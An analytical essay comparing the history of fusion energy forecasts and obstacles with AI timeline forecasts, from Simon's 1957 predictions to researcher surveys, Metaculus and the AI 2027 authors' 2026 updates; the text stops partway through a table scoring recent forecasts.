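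ZETA's operators believed the plasma was at about five million degrees. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025), a compilation of results from past experiments, puts the temperature of its nuclei at 0.09 keV, or roughly one million degrees.

Physicists had partly anticipated the problem. Thonemann and Cowhig had made their prediction conditional on stability, and the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov had warned a Harwell audience in 1956 that pinches could emit neutrons without true thermonuclear fusion. But nobody could calculate how severe the instabilities would be. Hendry and Lawson write that real plasmas were so complex that theorists could contribute little in the first half of the 1950s.

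### Leaks, and the Soviet tokamak

Spitzer's machine, the stellarator, held the plasma with external coils and did not need a large current through the plasma. This avoided the worst instabilities of the pinch, but heat and particles leaked out far faster than theory predicted. If only collisions moved particles across the magnetic field, doubling the field would cut the leak to a quarter. The measured losses were closer to a formula that David Bohm had published in 1949, in which doubling the field only halves the leak and a hotter plasma leaks faster. A reactor with losses that followed Bohm's formula would have been impractically large.

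Bohm had published two years before Spitzer built his first machine, so physicists had some warning. But Bohm's evidence came from electric arcs, so physicists could reasonably hope that a quieter plasma would behave better.

The tokamak showed that magnetic fields could hold a hot plasma. This Soviet design combines a strong field from outside coils with a current through the plasma. In 1968 Lev Artsimovich reported that the T-3 tokamak in Moscow had held a plasma at 10 million degrees for 20 milliseconds. Physicists were wary of such claims after ZETA, so a British team went to Moscow, measured the temperature itself and confirmed the result.

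In Wurzel and Hsu's data, T-3's confinement time, a measure of how long the plasma holds its heat, was 3 milliseconds. That was thirty times as long as in Princeton's Model C stellarator, and T-3's triple product was 200 times as high. The plasma itself lasted 20 milliseconds. Wurzel and Hsu warn that advocates of a design sometimes use the pulse length in place of the confinement time, which would have inflated T-3's triple product almost sevenfold.

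Princeton rebuilt its Model C stellarator as a tokamak, and by 1971 its triple product was nearly 700 times the stellarator's. After a decade, the disappointing losses ended within about three years.

### Turbulence and the discovery of 1982

Tokamaks lost heat more slowly than Bohm's formula implied, but still much faster than collisions could explain. Turbulence caused the extra loss. The temperature difference between the core and the edge drives small eddies that carry heat outwards. Physicists could not calculate this effect well enough to design a machine from theory, so they measured confinement in many tokamaks and fitted formulas to the results. In these formulas, bigger machines with larger currents hold heat longer. Designers therefore relied on size to improve confinement, even though nobody fully understood the turbulence, and this is a large part of why ITER is so big.

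The electric current in a plasma heats it less effectively as the temperature rises, so physicists began to inject beams of fast atoms as well. The beams raised the temperature, but around 1980 physicists found that the confinement time fell as the beam power increased.

In 1982 a group led by Friedrich Wagner at the ASDEX tokamak in Germany accidentally discovered that above a certain heating power, the turbulence at the edge of the plasma suddenly died down and the confinement time roughly doubled. Nobody had predicted this high-confinement mode, and most designs for tokamak power plants have since relied on it.

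The improvement created a new problem, because in this mode the pressure rises very steeply just inside the plasma's edge. This steep edge repeatedly collapses, throwing a burst of heat and particles at the wall. Existing tokamaks can tolerate the bursts, but large bursts in ITER would erode or melt the machine's inner surfaces. Physicists have learned to suppress them with small additional magnetic fields, and ITER's design includes coils for this purpose. But the bursts also sweep impurities out of the plasma, and suppressing the bursts removes that benefit.

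No other episode fits the explanation so well. The solution created the problem, and a planner in 1980 could not have allowed for either.

### JET, TFTR and the problems of scale

The next machines were large enough to come near breakeven. The Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) at Princeton produced about 11 megawatts of fusion power from 40 megawatts of heating in November 1994. In 1997, JET set its record by producing 16 megawatts from 26.

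*Nuclear fusion* (Windridge, 2018) revisits a 1988 forecast by two physicists, Paul Thomas of JET and Mike Key of the Rutherford Appleton Laboratory, who thought the next generation of experiments should be able to demonstrate ignition. Thirty years later, Thomas told Windridge that most of the planned machines had come to nothing or were badly delayed, because physicists had underestimated the scale of the work and the difficulty of paying for it. Windridge, who advises a fusion company, also blames funding. The forecast about the physics went untested because hardly any of those machines were built.

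JET's tritium experiments showed directly that the carbon tiles lining its walls trapped a good deal of the fuel. JET had used carbon because it withstands heat and does little harm if some of it enters the plasma. But a power plant could not keep losing scarce, radioactive tritium in its walls, so engineers refitted JET with beryllium and tungsten by 2011. Confinement was worse at first with the metal wall, and the operators had to learn to keep tungsten out of the core, where it radiates heat away.

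JET's last tritium campaigns, in 2021 and 2023, set records of 59 and then 69 megajoules for the energy released in one pulse. Their gains were only a little over half the 1997 figure. Wurzel and Hsu explain that the operators were trying to sustain long pulses and rehearse for ITER rather than set a record for gain.

Disruptions became a more serious problem as tokamaks grew. In a disruption, the plasma loses its current within milliseconds, which dumps heat on the wall and strains the surrounding structure. Soviet physicists saw disruptions in the 1960s, when plasmas held too little energy to do much damage. ITER's plasma will hold about 350 megajoules of heat, compared with roughly 10 in JET.

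Removing heat poses the same difficulty in routine operation. At ITER's full power, helium nuclei will deposit 100 megawatts in the plasma and the heating systems will add 50. All 150 megawatts must come out, and much of it will follow the magnetic field to narrow strips on a part of the wall called the divertor. Spitzer proposed a divertor in 1951, but measurements in the early 2010s implied that in ITER the heat would arrive in a band about a millimetre wide, narrower than the designers had assumed. Operators can spread the heat by adding a gas such as neon, which radiates some of it before it reaches the wall.

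### The laser that missed its date and then succeeded

NIF fires its beams into a small metal can, where they produce X-rays. The X-rays blast away the surface of a hollow pellet, and the recoil drives the rest inwards. If the centre gets hot enough, it ignites and the burn spreads through the colder fuel around it.

The National Ignition Campaign was NIF's attempt to meet the 2012 deadline. NIF's simulations had indicated that the laser was powerful enough for ignition. By the end of the campaign, the best shots had released only a few thousand joules, although the laser had delivered well over a million joules to each target.

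The pellets lost their round shape as they imploded. Small bumps on the shell grew as it accelerated, and some cold material mixed into the hot centre and cooled it. The X-rays pushed harder on some sides than on others, and part of the laser light scattered before it could be absorbed. The thin film that held the pellet in place and the tube used to fill it also left imprints on the shell. Laser physicists had known since at least the early 1970s that implosions were prone to instability. Their simulations included it but underestimated its effects.

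The team then changed the laser pulse to make the shell more stable, although the new pulse compressed it less. Later, the team switched from plastic to diamond shells and redesigned the can. Wurzel and Hsu list the results.

| Date of shot | Laser energy (MJ) | Fusion energy (MJ) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | 1.9 | 0.017 | 0.01 |
| August 2017 | 1.7 | 0.053 | 0.03 |
| February 2021 | 1.9 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
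| August 2021 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.69 |
| December 2022 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| February 2025 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| April 2025 | 2.1 | 8.6 | 4.1 |

In October 2018 Windridge reported that NIF's output was less than a thirtieth of what ignition required. Four years later NIF had passed that mark. Progress was abrupt because ignition is a threshold. Below it, the hot centre cools faster than fusion can heat it, so small improvements in the implosion add little. Near it, each improvement increases the fusion heating, which produces more fusion. Yields rose almost eightfold between February and August 2021. A forecaster who extrapolated the earlier results would have been far too pessimistic.

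The date of laser ignition depends on how ignition is defined. The National Academies equate it with breakeven, which NIF passed in December 2022. If ignition is defined physically, as fusion heating in the centre starting a burn that spreads, NIF had already achieved it in August 2021.

Neither event brought the laser close to being a power source. NIF draws about 300 megajoules of electricity for each shot and delivers about 2 megajoules to the target, an efficiency of about 0.7 per cent. Wurzel and Hsu give a rule of thumb that, in a practical plant, the gain multiplied by the efficiency of the heating system should be at least 10. For NIF's best shot the product is about 0.03. They expect a purpose-built laser to be about 10 per cent efficient, which would lower the required gain to 100, still 24 times NIF's best. A plant would also have to fire several times a second, whereas NIF needs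 hours between shots.

NIF's designers knew about these problems before it succeeded. The US government built NIF mainly for nuclear weapons research, for which the laser's efficiency and firing rate matter little, and the designers left it to others to develop the different laser that a power plant would need.

### How the triple product rose

The triple product makes it possible to compare machines across decades. The figures below are again from Wurzel and Hsu, with ITER's performance projected.

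| Machine | Year | Temperature of nuclei (keV) | Confinement time (s) | Triple product (keV s/m³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZETA | 1957 | 0.09 | 0.0001 | 9.0 × 10¹⁴ |
| T-3 | 1969 | 0.3 | 0.003 | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| PLT, Princeton | 1976 | 1.5 | 0.04 | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Alcator C, MIT | 1984 | 1.5 | 0.05 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| JET | 1991 | 18.6 | 0.8 | 6.1 × 10²⁰ |
| TFTR | 1995 | 43 | 0.28 | 7.9 × 10²⁰ |
| ITER (projected) | 2039 | 20 | 3.7 | 7.4 × 10²¹ |

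From ZETA to TFTR, the triple product rose by a factor of nearly 900,000 in 38 years. Between T-3 and TFTR it doubled about every 1.7 years, a pace comparable to that of computer chips. Physicists who promised rapid progress in the 1970s and 1980s were right about the triple product.

TFTR set the tokamak record in February 1995, by the date in Wurzel and Hsu's data (their text says 1996), and no tokamak in their 2025 compilation had beaten it. If the earlier pace had continued, a machine would have reached ITER's projected value in about 2000. Physicists could still improve on the record, but they needed a much larger machine or much stronger magnets, and for thirty years nobody finished building a machine with either.

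The triple product can also be a misleading guide to gain. TFTR's record exceeds the value the formula gives for breakeven at 14 keV, yet the gain in that shot was only 0.16. JET's best shot had a lower triple product, about 4.7 × 10²⁰, but four times the gain. This is partly because TFTR's nuclei were hotter than they needed to be. At their temperature of 43 keV, breakeven requires nearly three times the triple product that it does at 14 keV.

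The NIF shot that ignited in August 2021 had a slightly lower triple product than one from 2017, but released about 25 times as much energy. The 2021 plasma was more than twice as hot, but ignition made it blow apart sooner, which shortened the confinement time. Wurzel and Hsu conclude that the triple product is no longer useful for judging laser fusion past ignition.

The factors that the triple product omits matter more for the forecasts. Lawson took a gain of 2 as the least that would be useful. Wurzel and Hsu think a practical magnetic plant needs about 20, because it must convert heat to electricity and use some of that electricity to heat the plasma. They add that the cost and complexity of the machinery, its materials, its fuel supply, its maintenance and public acceptance matter as much as gain. The triple product includes none of these, so it could grow nearly a millionfold while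 most of the work on a power plant had barely begun.

### Problems that physicists postponed

Neutrons carry four-fifths of the energy from deuterium–tritium fusion, so a power plant has to capture their energy. The neutrons also knock atoms in the surrounding steel out of place, make some of the steel radioactive and create gas bubbles that embrittle it. Eugene Wigner predicted in 1942 that neutrons would damage the graphite in fission reactors in a similar way. By the early 1950s, as Hendry and Lawson report, the Harwell group had concluded that quartz and other chemical compounds were probably unsuitable for a fusion reactor's vessel, because bombardment and radiation would break them down.

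In 1950, the neutrons from fusion looked like an advantage. Cockcroft wanted to keep fusion research secret partly because a fusion machine might supply enough of them to make plutonium.

Seventy years later, engineers still cannot properly test materials for a fusion power plant. Fission reactors produce lower-energy neutrons than fusion does, and ITER will run too little to expose its walls to anything near a commercial plant's neutron dose. Physicists have planned a dedicated neutron source since the 1990s, but nobody has operated one at the required strength.

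Tritium supply has a similar history. Tritium has a half-life of 12.3 years and hardly occurs in nature, so anyone who chose it as a fuel knew that a plant would have to make its own. The reaction for making it was also known by 1954, when the United States tested hydrogen bombs in which neutrons turned lithium into tritium during the explosion.

Rafelski and Steinmetz explain why breeding tritium in a reactor is hard. A plant that delivers a gigawatt of electricity would burn about 160 kilograms of tritium a year, several times the civilian stock. Each fusion reaction consumes one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, which can make one new tritium nucleus if it strikes lithium-6. Even if every neutron did so, there would be no surplus to cover decay and losses, for which Rafelski and Steinmetz allow 5 per cent. The lithium blanket must therefore surround the plasma almost completely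 and contain a material that multiplies neutrons. It must also carry away the heat that drives the turbines.

Rafelski and Steinmetz call this combination the central unsolved challenge of deuterium–tritium power and argue that it is probably harder than scaling up the existing machines. They favour fuels that release few or no neutrons, which gives them a reason to stress the difficulty, but their arithmetic does not depend on that preference, and no fusion machine has ever bred its own fuel. By contrast, Wurzel and Hsu's calculation of energy gain includes the blanket only as a factor of about 1.15 on the power output, to account for the extra heat from the lithium reaction.

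It made sense to leave these problems until later, because a blanket had nothing to absorb until a plasma produced plenty of neutrons, and money spent on one would have been wasted if confinement had failed. But postponing the work did not shorten it. A forecaster who expected power plants soon after a successful plasma experiment still needed to allow years for developing materials and blankets, and could have done so as easily in 1971 as today.

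Some companies try to avoid these problems. Helion plans to fuse deuterium with helium-3, which produces far fewer neutrons and does not require a lithium blanket. However, the plasma conditions it needs are harder to achieve. By Wurzel and Hsu's figures, breakeven with this fuel takes about 48 times the triple product that deuterium–tritium needs, if nuclei and electrons are equally hot. Helion's electrons would be cooler, which would change this figure. Its plan to recover energy directly as electricity is also sound in principle. A machine that recovered 95 per cent of its output and reused it with 90 per cent efficiency could make net electricity at a gain of only 0.5.

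A new design can also bring back problems that tokamaks solved decades ago. The highest triple product TAE had reached by 2021 was about 1/3,400 of TFTR's. In a 2018 experiment, General Fusion used explosives to compress a plasma and heat it. Wurzel and Hsu report that the density rose sharply but the nuclei warmed only from 600 to 629 electronvolts. The compression took 139 microseconds, but the electrons lost their heat in about 50.

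### Discovered, underestimated or deferred

If each solution exposed an uncounted problem, physicists should have learned of each obstacle only after they had overcome the one before. The table shows when they first recognized each obstacle described above, so we can test this against the record.

| Obstacle | First recognised | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Pinch instabilities | about 1950 | underestimated |
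| Rapid leakage from stellarators | 1949, in electric arcs | underestimated |
| Loss of confinement under strong heating | about 1980 | discovered |
| Edge bursts | 1982 | discovered |
| Tritium trapped in carbon walls | 1990s, in its full extent | underestimated |
| Disruptions | 1960s | deferred |
| Heat exhaust | 1951 | deferred, then underestimated |
| Unstable laser implosions | early 1970s | underestimated |
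| Inefficient, slow-firing laser | before NIF was built | deferred |
| Neutron damage | 1940s | deferred |
| Tritium breeding | by 1954 | deferred |

Only two of the eleven problems were plainly unknown until an experiment revealed them. The choice of problems and some of the labels are debatable, but reclassifying two or three would still leave such discoveries in the minority. More often, physicists knew a problem existed but misjudged its size, or knew it was large but worked on something else first.

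Evidence that physicists recognized these problems early also needs some care. In 1958 Edward Teller listed the difficulties that he said a group at Los Alamos had understood in 1946, including impurities, radiation and particles drifting to the walls. Hendry and Lawson found no evidence that the group had seen the details so clearly, and they read the list as a claim to priority. The people who set the dates may also never have heard about a problem that one physicist mentioned in passing. These doubts weaken the case that the instabilities were recognized early more than they do for tritium, which no one could have overlooked when choosing the fuel.

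A schedule written in 1971 could have included a neutron source and a breeding blanket by name, but it could have accounted for the edge bursts of 1982 only through a general allowance for surprises.

Faulty components, rather than unsolved physics, caused some of ITER's latest delay. In 2022 ITER disclosed that sections of its vacuum vessel had arrived with edges too uneven to weld as planned, and that cooling pipes on its thermal shields had corroded and cracked. Workers had to remove and repair a section they had already installed. Faults like these are ordinary in large construction projects, and they did not reveal a new obstacle to fusion.

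## What AI forecasters predicted, from 1957 to 2026

In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, said that machines could already think, learn and create, and that "in a visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He gave no date for this, but he predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, which in fact took forty. Forecasters have since put human-level AI anywhere from the 1970s to beyond 2100. Until about 2016 their dates mostly moved later, as fusion dates did. Since then, surveyed AI researchers have moved their dates almost twenty years earlier.

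### The early optimists

In his best-known forecast, Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. Writers usually date the forecast to 1965, which puts the deadline at 1985. Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original texts of many early predictions, dates it to 1960, which puts the deadline at 1980. The forecast was wrong on either date, but it was also less sweeping than it sounds. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant anything like HLMI, and in the same passage Simon expected people to keep their greatest advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem-solving and face-to-face service.

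In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but this famous forecast may have been made up. Minsky denied saying it, and a researcher who had helped the journalist complained that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. The article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". Minsky's documented forecasts were less specific. In 1961, aged 33, he said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence within "our lifetime", but they had not done so when he died in 2016. John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI project, was quoted in 1977 as expecting success in "five to 500 years", a range too wide to be much use as a forecast.

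The mathematician I. J. Good made several dated forecasts, so we can see how one person's predictions moved. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he predicted that a machine able to set off an explosion of scientific progress would arrive in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent" machine, one far better than any person at all intellectual work, in about 1994, give or take ten years. The last two events are similar enough to compare, and the predicted date moved 16 years later in eight years, a slip rate of 2, the same as in Turchi's complaint about fusion.

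In 1972, Donald Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near the field, and few seem to have shared this optimism. Muehlhauser reports that 27 per cent expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent in more than 50 years. The field had already had several disappointments by then, so the survey can't show how many researchers would have agreed with Simon in 1960.

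Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The next boom, in the early 1980s, was mostly about "expert systems", programs that did narrow commercial jobs such as configuring computer orders. So the people who kept publishing dates for human-level AI were an unusual group, which affects every collection of their predictions.

### Ninety-five predictions

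The claim that AI is always about twenty years away rests largely on one such collection. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed 95 dated predictions from a database of 257 statements about AI going back to 1950. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. He used dates for partial or superintelligent AI without adjusting them, so the list mixes milestones, as Takeda and colleagues' list of fusion remarks does.

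Armstrong and Sotala used the list to test two popular beliefs. One, known as the Maes-Garreau law, is that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, in time to save them. The forecaster's life expectancy could be estimated for 55 predictions. Only 12 of these, or 22 per cent, fell within five years of the expected death, so Armstrong and Sotala rejected the law.

The other belief is that AI is always 15 to 25 years away. Only 34 of the 95 predictions, or 36 per cent, put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the claim, although they called the evidence weak. The belief they rejected did not do much worse in its own test, which also used a window about ten years wide.

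A cluster of predictions at a fixed distance would imply a slip rate of 1 only if that distance stayed the same over the decades. Armstrong and Sotala's counts pool predictions from all periods, so they can't show this directly. As further evidence, Armstrong and Sotala point out that 15 predictions that had already failed, mostly from before the 1990s, show a similar pattern. But a prediction made in 1970 could have failed by 2012 only if it put AI less than 42 years away, so the failed predictions exclude long waits whose dates had not yet passed.

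Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts made almost identical predictions, and concluded that there was no such thing as an expert on AI dates. In 2016 AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, found that this result came from a misread spreadsheet. The public data didn't record whether a forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had used a column that showed whether a prediction rested on "expert authority", meaning an expert's unexplained judgement, instead of a model or an argument. That column marked 62 predictions, the same number as the paper's "experts", and Sotala agreed that this must have been the mistake. Five people, including Good and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, were counted as both experts and non-experts.

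Armstrong then sorted an edited version of the data by the forecaster's occupation.

| Group | 10 to 25 years away | More than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The data are sparse, as Armstrong warned, but the groups do seem to differ. It is mainly futurists and people who set out to build general AI who tend to put AI 10 to 25 years away. Ordinary AI researchers put it more than 75 years away almost as often as 10 to 25. Muehlhauser found a similar problem with a collection of individual forecasts, about 70 per cent of which came from the earliest AI scientists, from a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, or from people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

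### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys reduce this problem because the organisers choose whom to ask. AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. It published the results of the latest one in September 2026. The headline result is the year by which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has an estimated 50 per cent chance of arriving.

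Analysts calculate that year from the survey answers. Some respondents say how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent. Others say how likely HLMI is within fixed numbers of years, and their answers tend to imply later dates. Each person supplies three pairs of a year and a probability, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* The analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. The published date is the year in which the combined curve reaches 50 per cent, which may not be a year that any respondent gave.

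The HLMI dates below and the 2024 date for automating all occupations come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the latest survey. The slip rates are based on whole calendar years between surveys.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | Years away | Slip rate since previous survey | 50% chance that all occupations are automatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | – | – |
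| 2022 | 2059 | 37 | −0.3 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | −12 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | −5 | 2098 |

Over the eight years, the HLMI date moved 19 years earlier, a slip rate of about −2.4. Most of the movement came after 2022. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) described its result as about eight years shorter than in 2016, but this referred to the time remaining until HLMI, and six of the eight years were the time that had passed between the surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes the next move as 13 years instead of 12, because the later publication put the 2022 date at 2060.

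The big jump has at least two possible causes. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and AI Impacts also widened its sample from authors at two conferences to authors at six conferences and journals. The wider sample can't explain the whole trend, because the 2024 survey drew on the same six venues and its forecast date was another five years earlier.

The sample has other weaknesses. For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses (about 10 per cent) and used 1,580 of them. It thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues it samples. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published.

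How negative the slip rate looks depends on which survey the series starts with. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which respondents gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by about 2040 to 2050, 11 to 21 years earlier than the date in the 2016 survey. Part of the difference must come from the respondents and the question, since many respondents had attended conferences on AGI, and HLMI in this survey only had to match a typical person in most professions. But if the series began in 2013 instead of 2016, the date would barely have moved by 2024.

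Michie's 1972 survey allows a much longer comparison. Its median respondent expected human-level machines between 1992 and 2022. If the answers were spread evenly within that range, the median date was about 2014. The date in the 2016 survey was 2061, so the forecast slipped 47 years in 44, a rate of 1.07 years per year. The true rate could be anywhere between 0.9 and 1.6, and the definitions differ, since HLMI must also be cheaper than human workers. Even so, Bostrom's remark that the date was receding by a year per year fairly described the surveys on either side of it, though it stopped being accurate soon afterwards.

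### Every task and every occupation

Respondents to the 2024 survey expected machines to be able to do every task by 2042 but every occupation only by 2098. This 56-year gap makes little sense if occupations are just bundles of tasks. In the 2022 survey, the gap was more than a century.

In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the questions about tasks and occupations both ask what machines could do, and respondents are told to consider feasibility, not adoption. This wording doesn't support the explanation in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the date for occupations is later because it requires economic deployment as well as capability. The gap may instead come from what respondents picture. Before the occupations question, the survey asks about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and invites respondents to think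 of one that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of such a job will probably give a later date than someone asked about "tasks" in general. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts itself says the reason for the gap is unclear.

The occupations date also moved 66 years earlier between 2022 and 2024. Two years of technical progress couldn't plausibly justify such a change on its own, so many respondents can't have had firm views about the next century. Adamczewski pools the answers to the two questions, which gives a 20 per cent chance by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103. That 55-year range describes the researchers' uncertainty better than either median.

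A smaller and more recent poll gave much earlier dates. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the publication Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in October 2026. About 22 per cent thought AGI already existed, another 24 per cent expected it within two years and 19 per cent in three to five years. The poll defined AGI as a system that matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks, but not necessarily on every task or on physical work. More than half the respondents still thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is too small and the definition too loose for the poll to extend the AI Impacts series.

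### Metaculus and the expert panel

Other groups' forecasts have moved in the opposite direction. In August 2025, the median date for the first "weakly general" AI on Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events, was April 2027. By July 2026, it was August 2028. The date slipped 16 months in 11 months, a slip rate of about 1.5, and the milestone went from 20 months away to 25.

The question requires a single system that passes several tests, including a conversation with judges, a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The date can slip even while AI improves, if nobody puts one system through all the tests. A second Metaculus question, about the first "general" AI system, has harder tests that include physical work. Its median forecast in July 2026 was October 2032. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* found that prediction markets and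 models that extrapolate from computing power also gave central estimates in the 2030s.

The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records at forecasting world events) gives later dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert expects AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

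Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The experts' median probability that most of the panel will agree by then that AGI exists was 80 per cent. Because 2050 is the median date under that assumption, the experts in effect gave AGI roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050, and their unconditional median would be later. The definition is also demanding, since AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. As with the AI Impacts question about all occupations, the date therefore depends on the last occupation in which AI meets the standard.

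### The authors of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is one of the most widely discussed recent AI forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published the scenario in April 2025 with colleagues at his AI Futures Project. According to the summary in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, AI agents improve gradually until 2027, when they become good enough at programming to speed up AI research. AI then passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence, well beyond any human, by early 2028.

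A scenario describes one course of events, usually the most likely one. Its dates tend to be earlier than a forecaster's median date, because a project can run decades late but only a few years early. Scott Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, but in *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he gives only a 25 per cent chance that an AI able to do 90 per cent of knowledge jobs will exist by 2027. He gives a 50 per cent chance by 2034 and 75 per cent by 2045.

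Journalists often missed this distinction when the group published a new model in December 2025. The model's central dates were May 2031 for an AI that could do nearly all software development and July 2034 for superintelligence, according to 一色 (2026) in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*. He attributes the later dates to limits that the new model added, such as shortages of electricity and chips. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* described a delay of about three years. But Kokotajlo told readers that the group's dates had already been later than 2027 when it published the scenario, and were now "a bit longer still". His own date was around 2030. The headlines compared the most likely dates from the earlier forecast with the central dates from the new one, which made the slip look larger than it was.

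The dates then moved earlier again. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's forecast moved earlier by a similar amount. An automated coder exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In August, the AI Futures Project described its timelines as "slightly shorter".

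A larger change came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development by much. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Milestone | Predicted date |
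|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* scenario | superintelligence | early 2028 |
| December 2025 | the group's model | superintelligence | July 2034 |
| December 2025 | the group's model | automated coder | May 2031 |
| Early 2026 | Kokotajlo | automated coder | late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | automated coder | mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | superhuman AI researcher | 50% chance before 2029 |
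| November 2026 | all the authors | superhuman AI researcher | likely in 2027 |

Only two rows in the table share both a forecaster and a milestone. They show Kokotajlo's date for the automated coder moving about a year and a half earlier in roughly three months. Lifland's change in November was bigger. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that his median for a superhuman AI researcher had been about 2030 and was now 2027. A rate calculated over a few months would be very large, but it would describe one revision, not a trend. Any single update is weak evidence, since the same small group moved its dates later in December and earlier in April and November.

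### The evidence behind the November update

The group's main evidence was a report on the AI company Anthropic by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not have been surprising, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a speed-up of about 1.7 times due to AI (80 per cent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2^0.8, or 1.74). They reckon this speed-up came five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. According to Mowshowitz, Kokotajlo had given such an acceleration about a 4 per cent chance.

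Outsiders can't check most of this. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but that the company redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up its research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much". Several well-known forecasters became more alarmed within the same few weeks. Mother Jones describes them as a small world, and many were reacting to the same report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be.

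Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses other companies' records to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. He compares forecasts based on test tasks with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI for messier, real work. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completed reliably grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* implied, and he finds that the gap is widening. He uses little Anthropic data because the company has not published the same kind of detail. The two sides therefore rely on different companies, and both could be right if Anthropic's use of AI is now more advanced than at the other companies; otherwise, one of the two measures is misleading.

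Mowshowitz accepts the direction of the change but thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. The group itself gives only a 35 to 65 per cent chance that a later milestone, AI that could automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028.

The November forecast may be hard to score because it assumes no substantial slowdown in AI development. Lifland and colleagues are urging companies and governments to slow down, and some companies paused parts of their training in 2026. If a substantial slowdown happens and no superhuman AI researcher appears in 2027, the forecast will be untested, as fusion forecasts were when the expected funding never came. Unlike many fusion forecasters, though, Lifland and colleagues stated their condition in advance.

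### How recent forecasts have scored

Kokotajlo already has a record on short-range forecasts. In 2021 he described what he expected of AI over the next five years, and in 2025 Alexander judged the description largely right so far. Alexander was working with Kokotajlo by then, so he was not a neutral judge, but he did list errors. US restrictions on chip exports to China and AI's success against people at the board game Diplomacy both came earlier than Kokotajlo had predicted, and the wave of AI-generated propaganda he expected had not appeared.

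In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts from several groups with about 18 months of results. He included his own, most of which were also too slow.

| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Todd: score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
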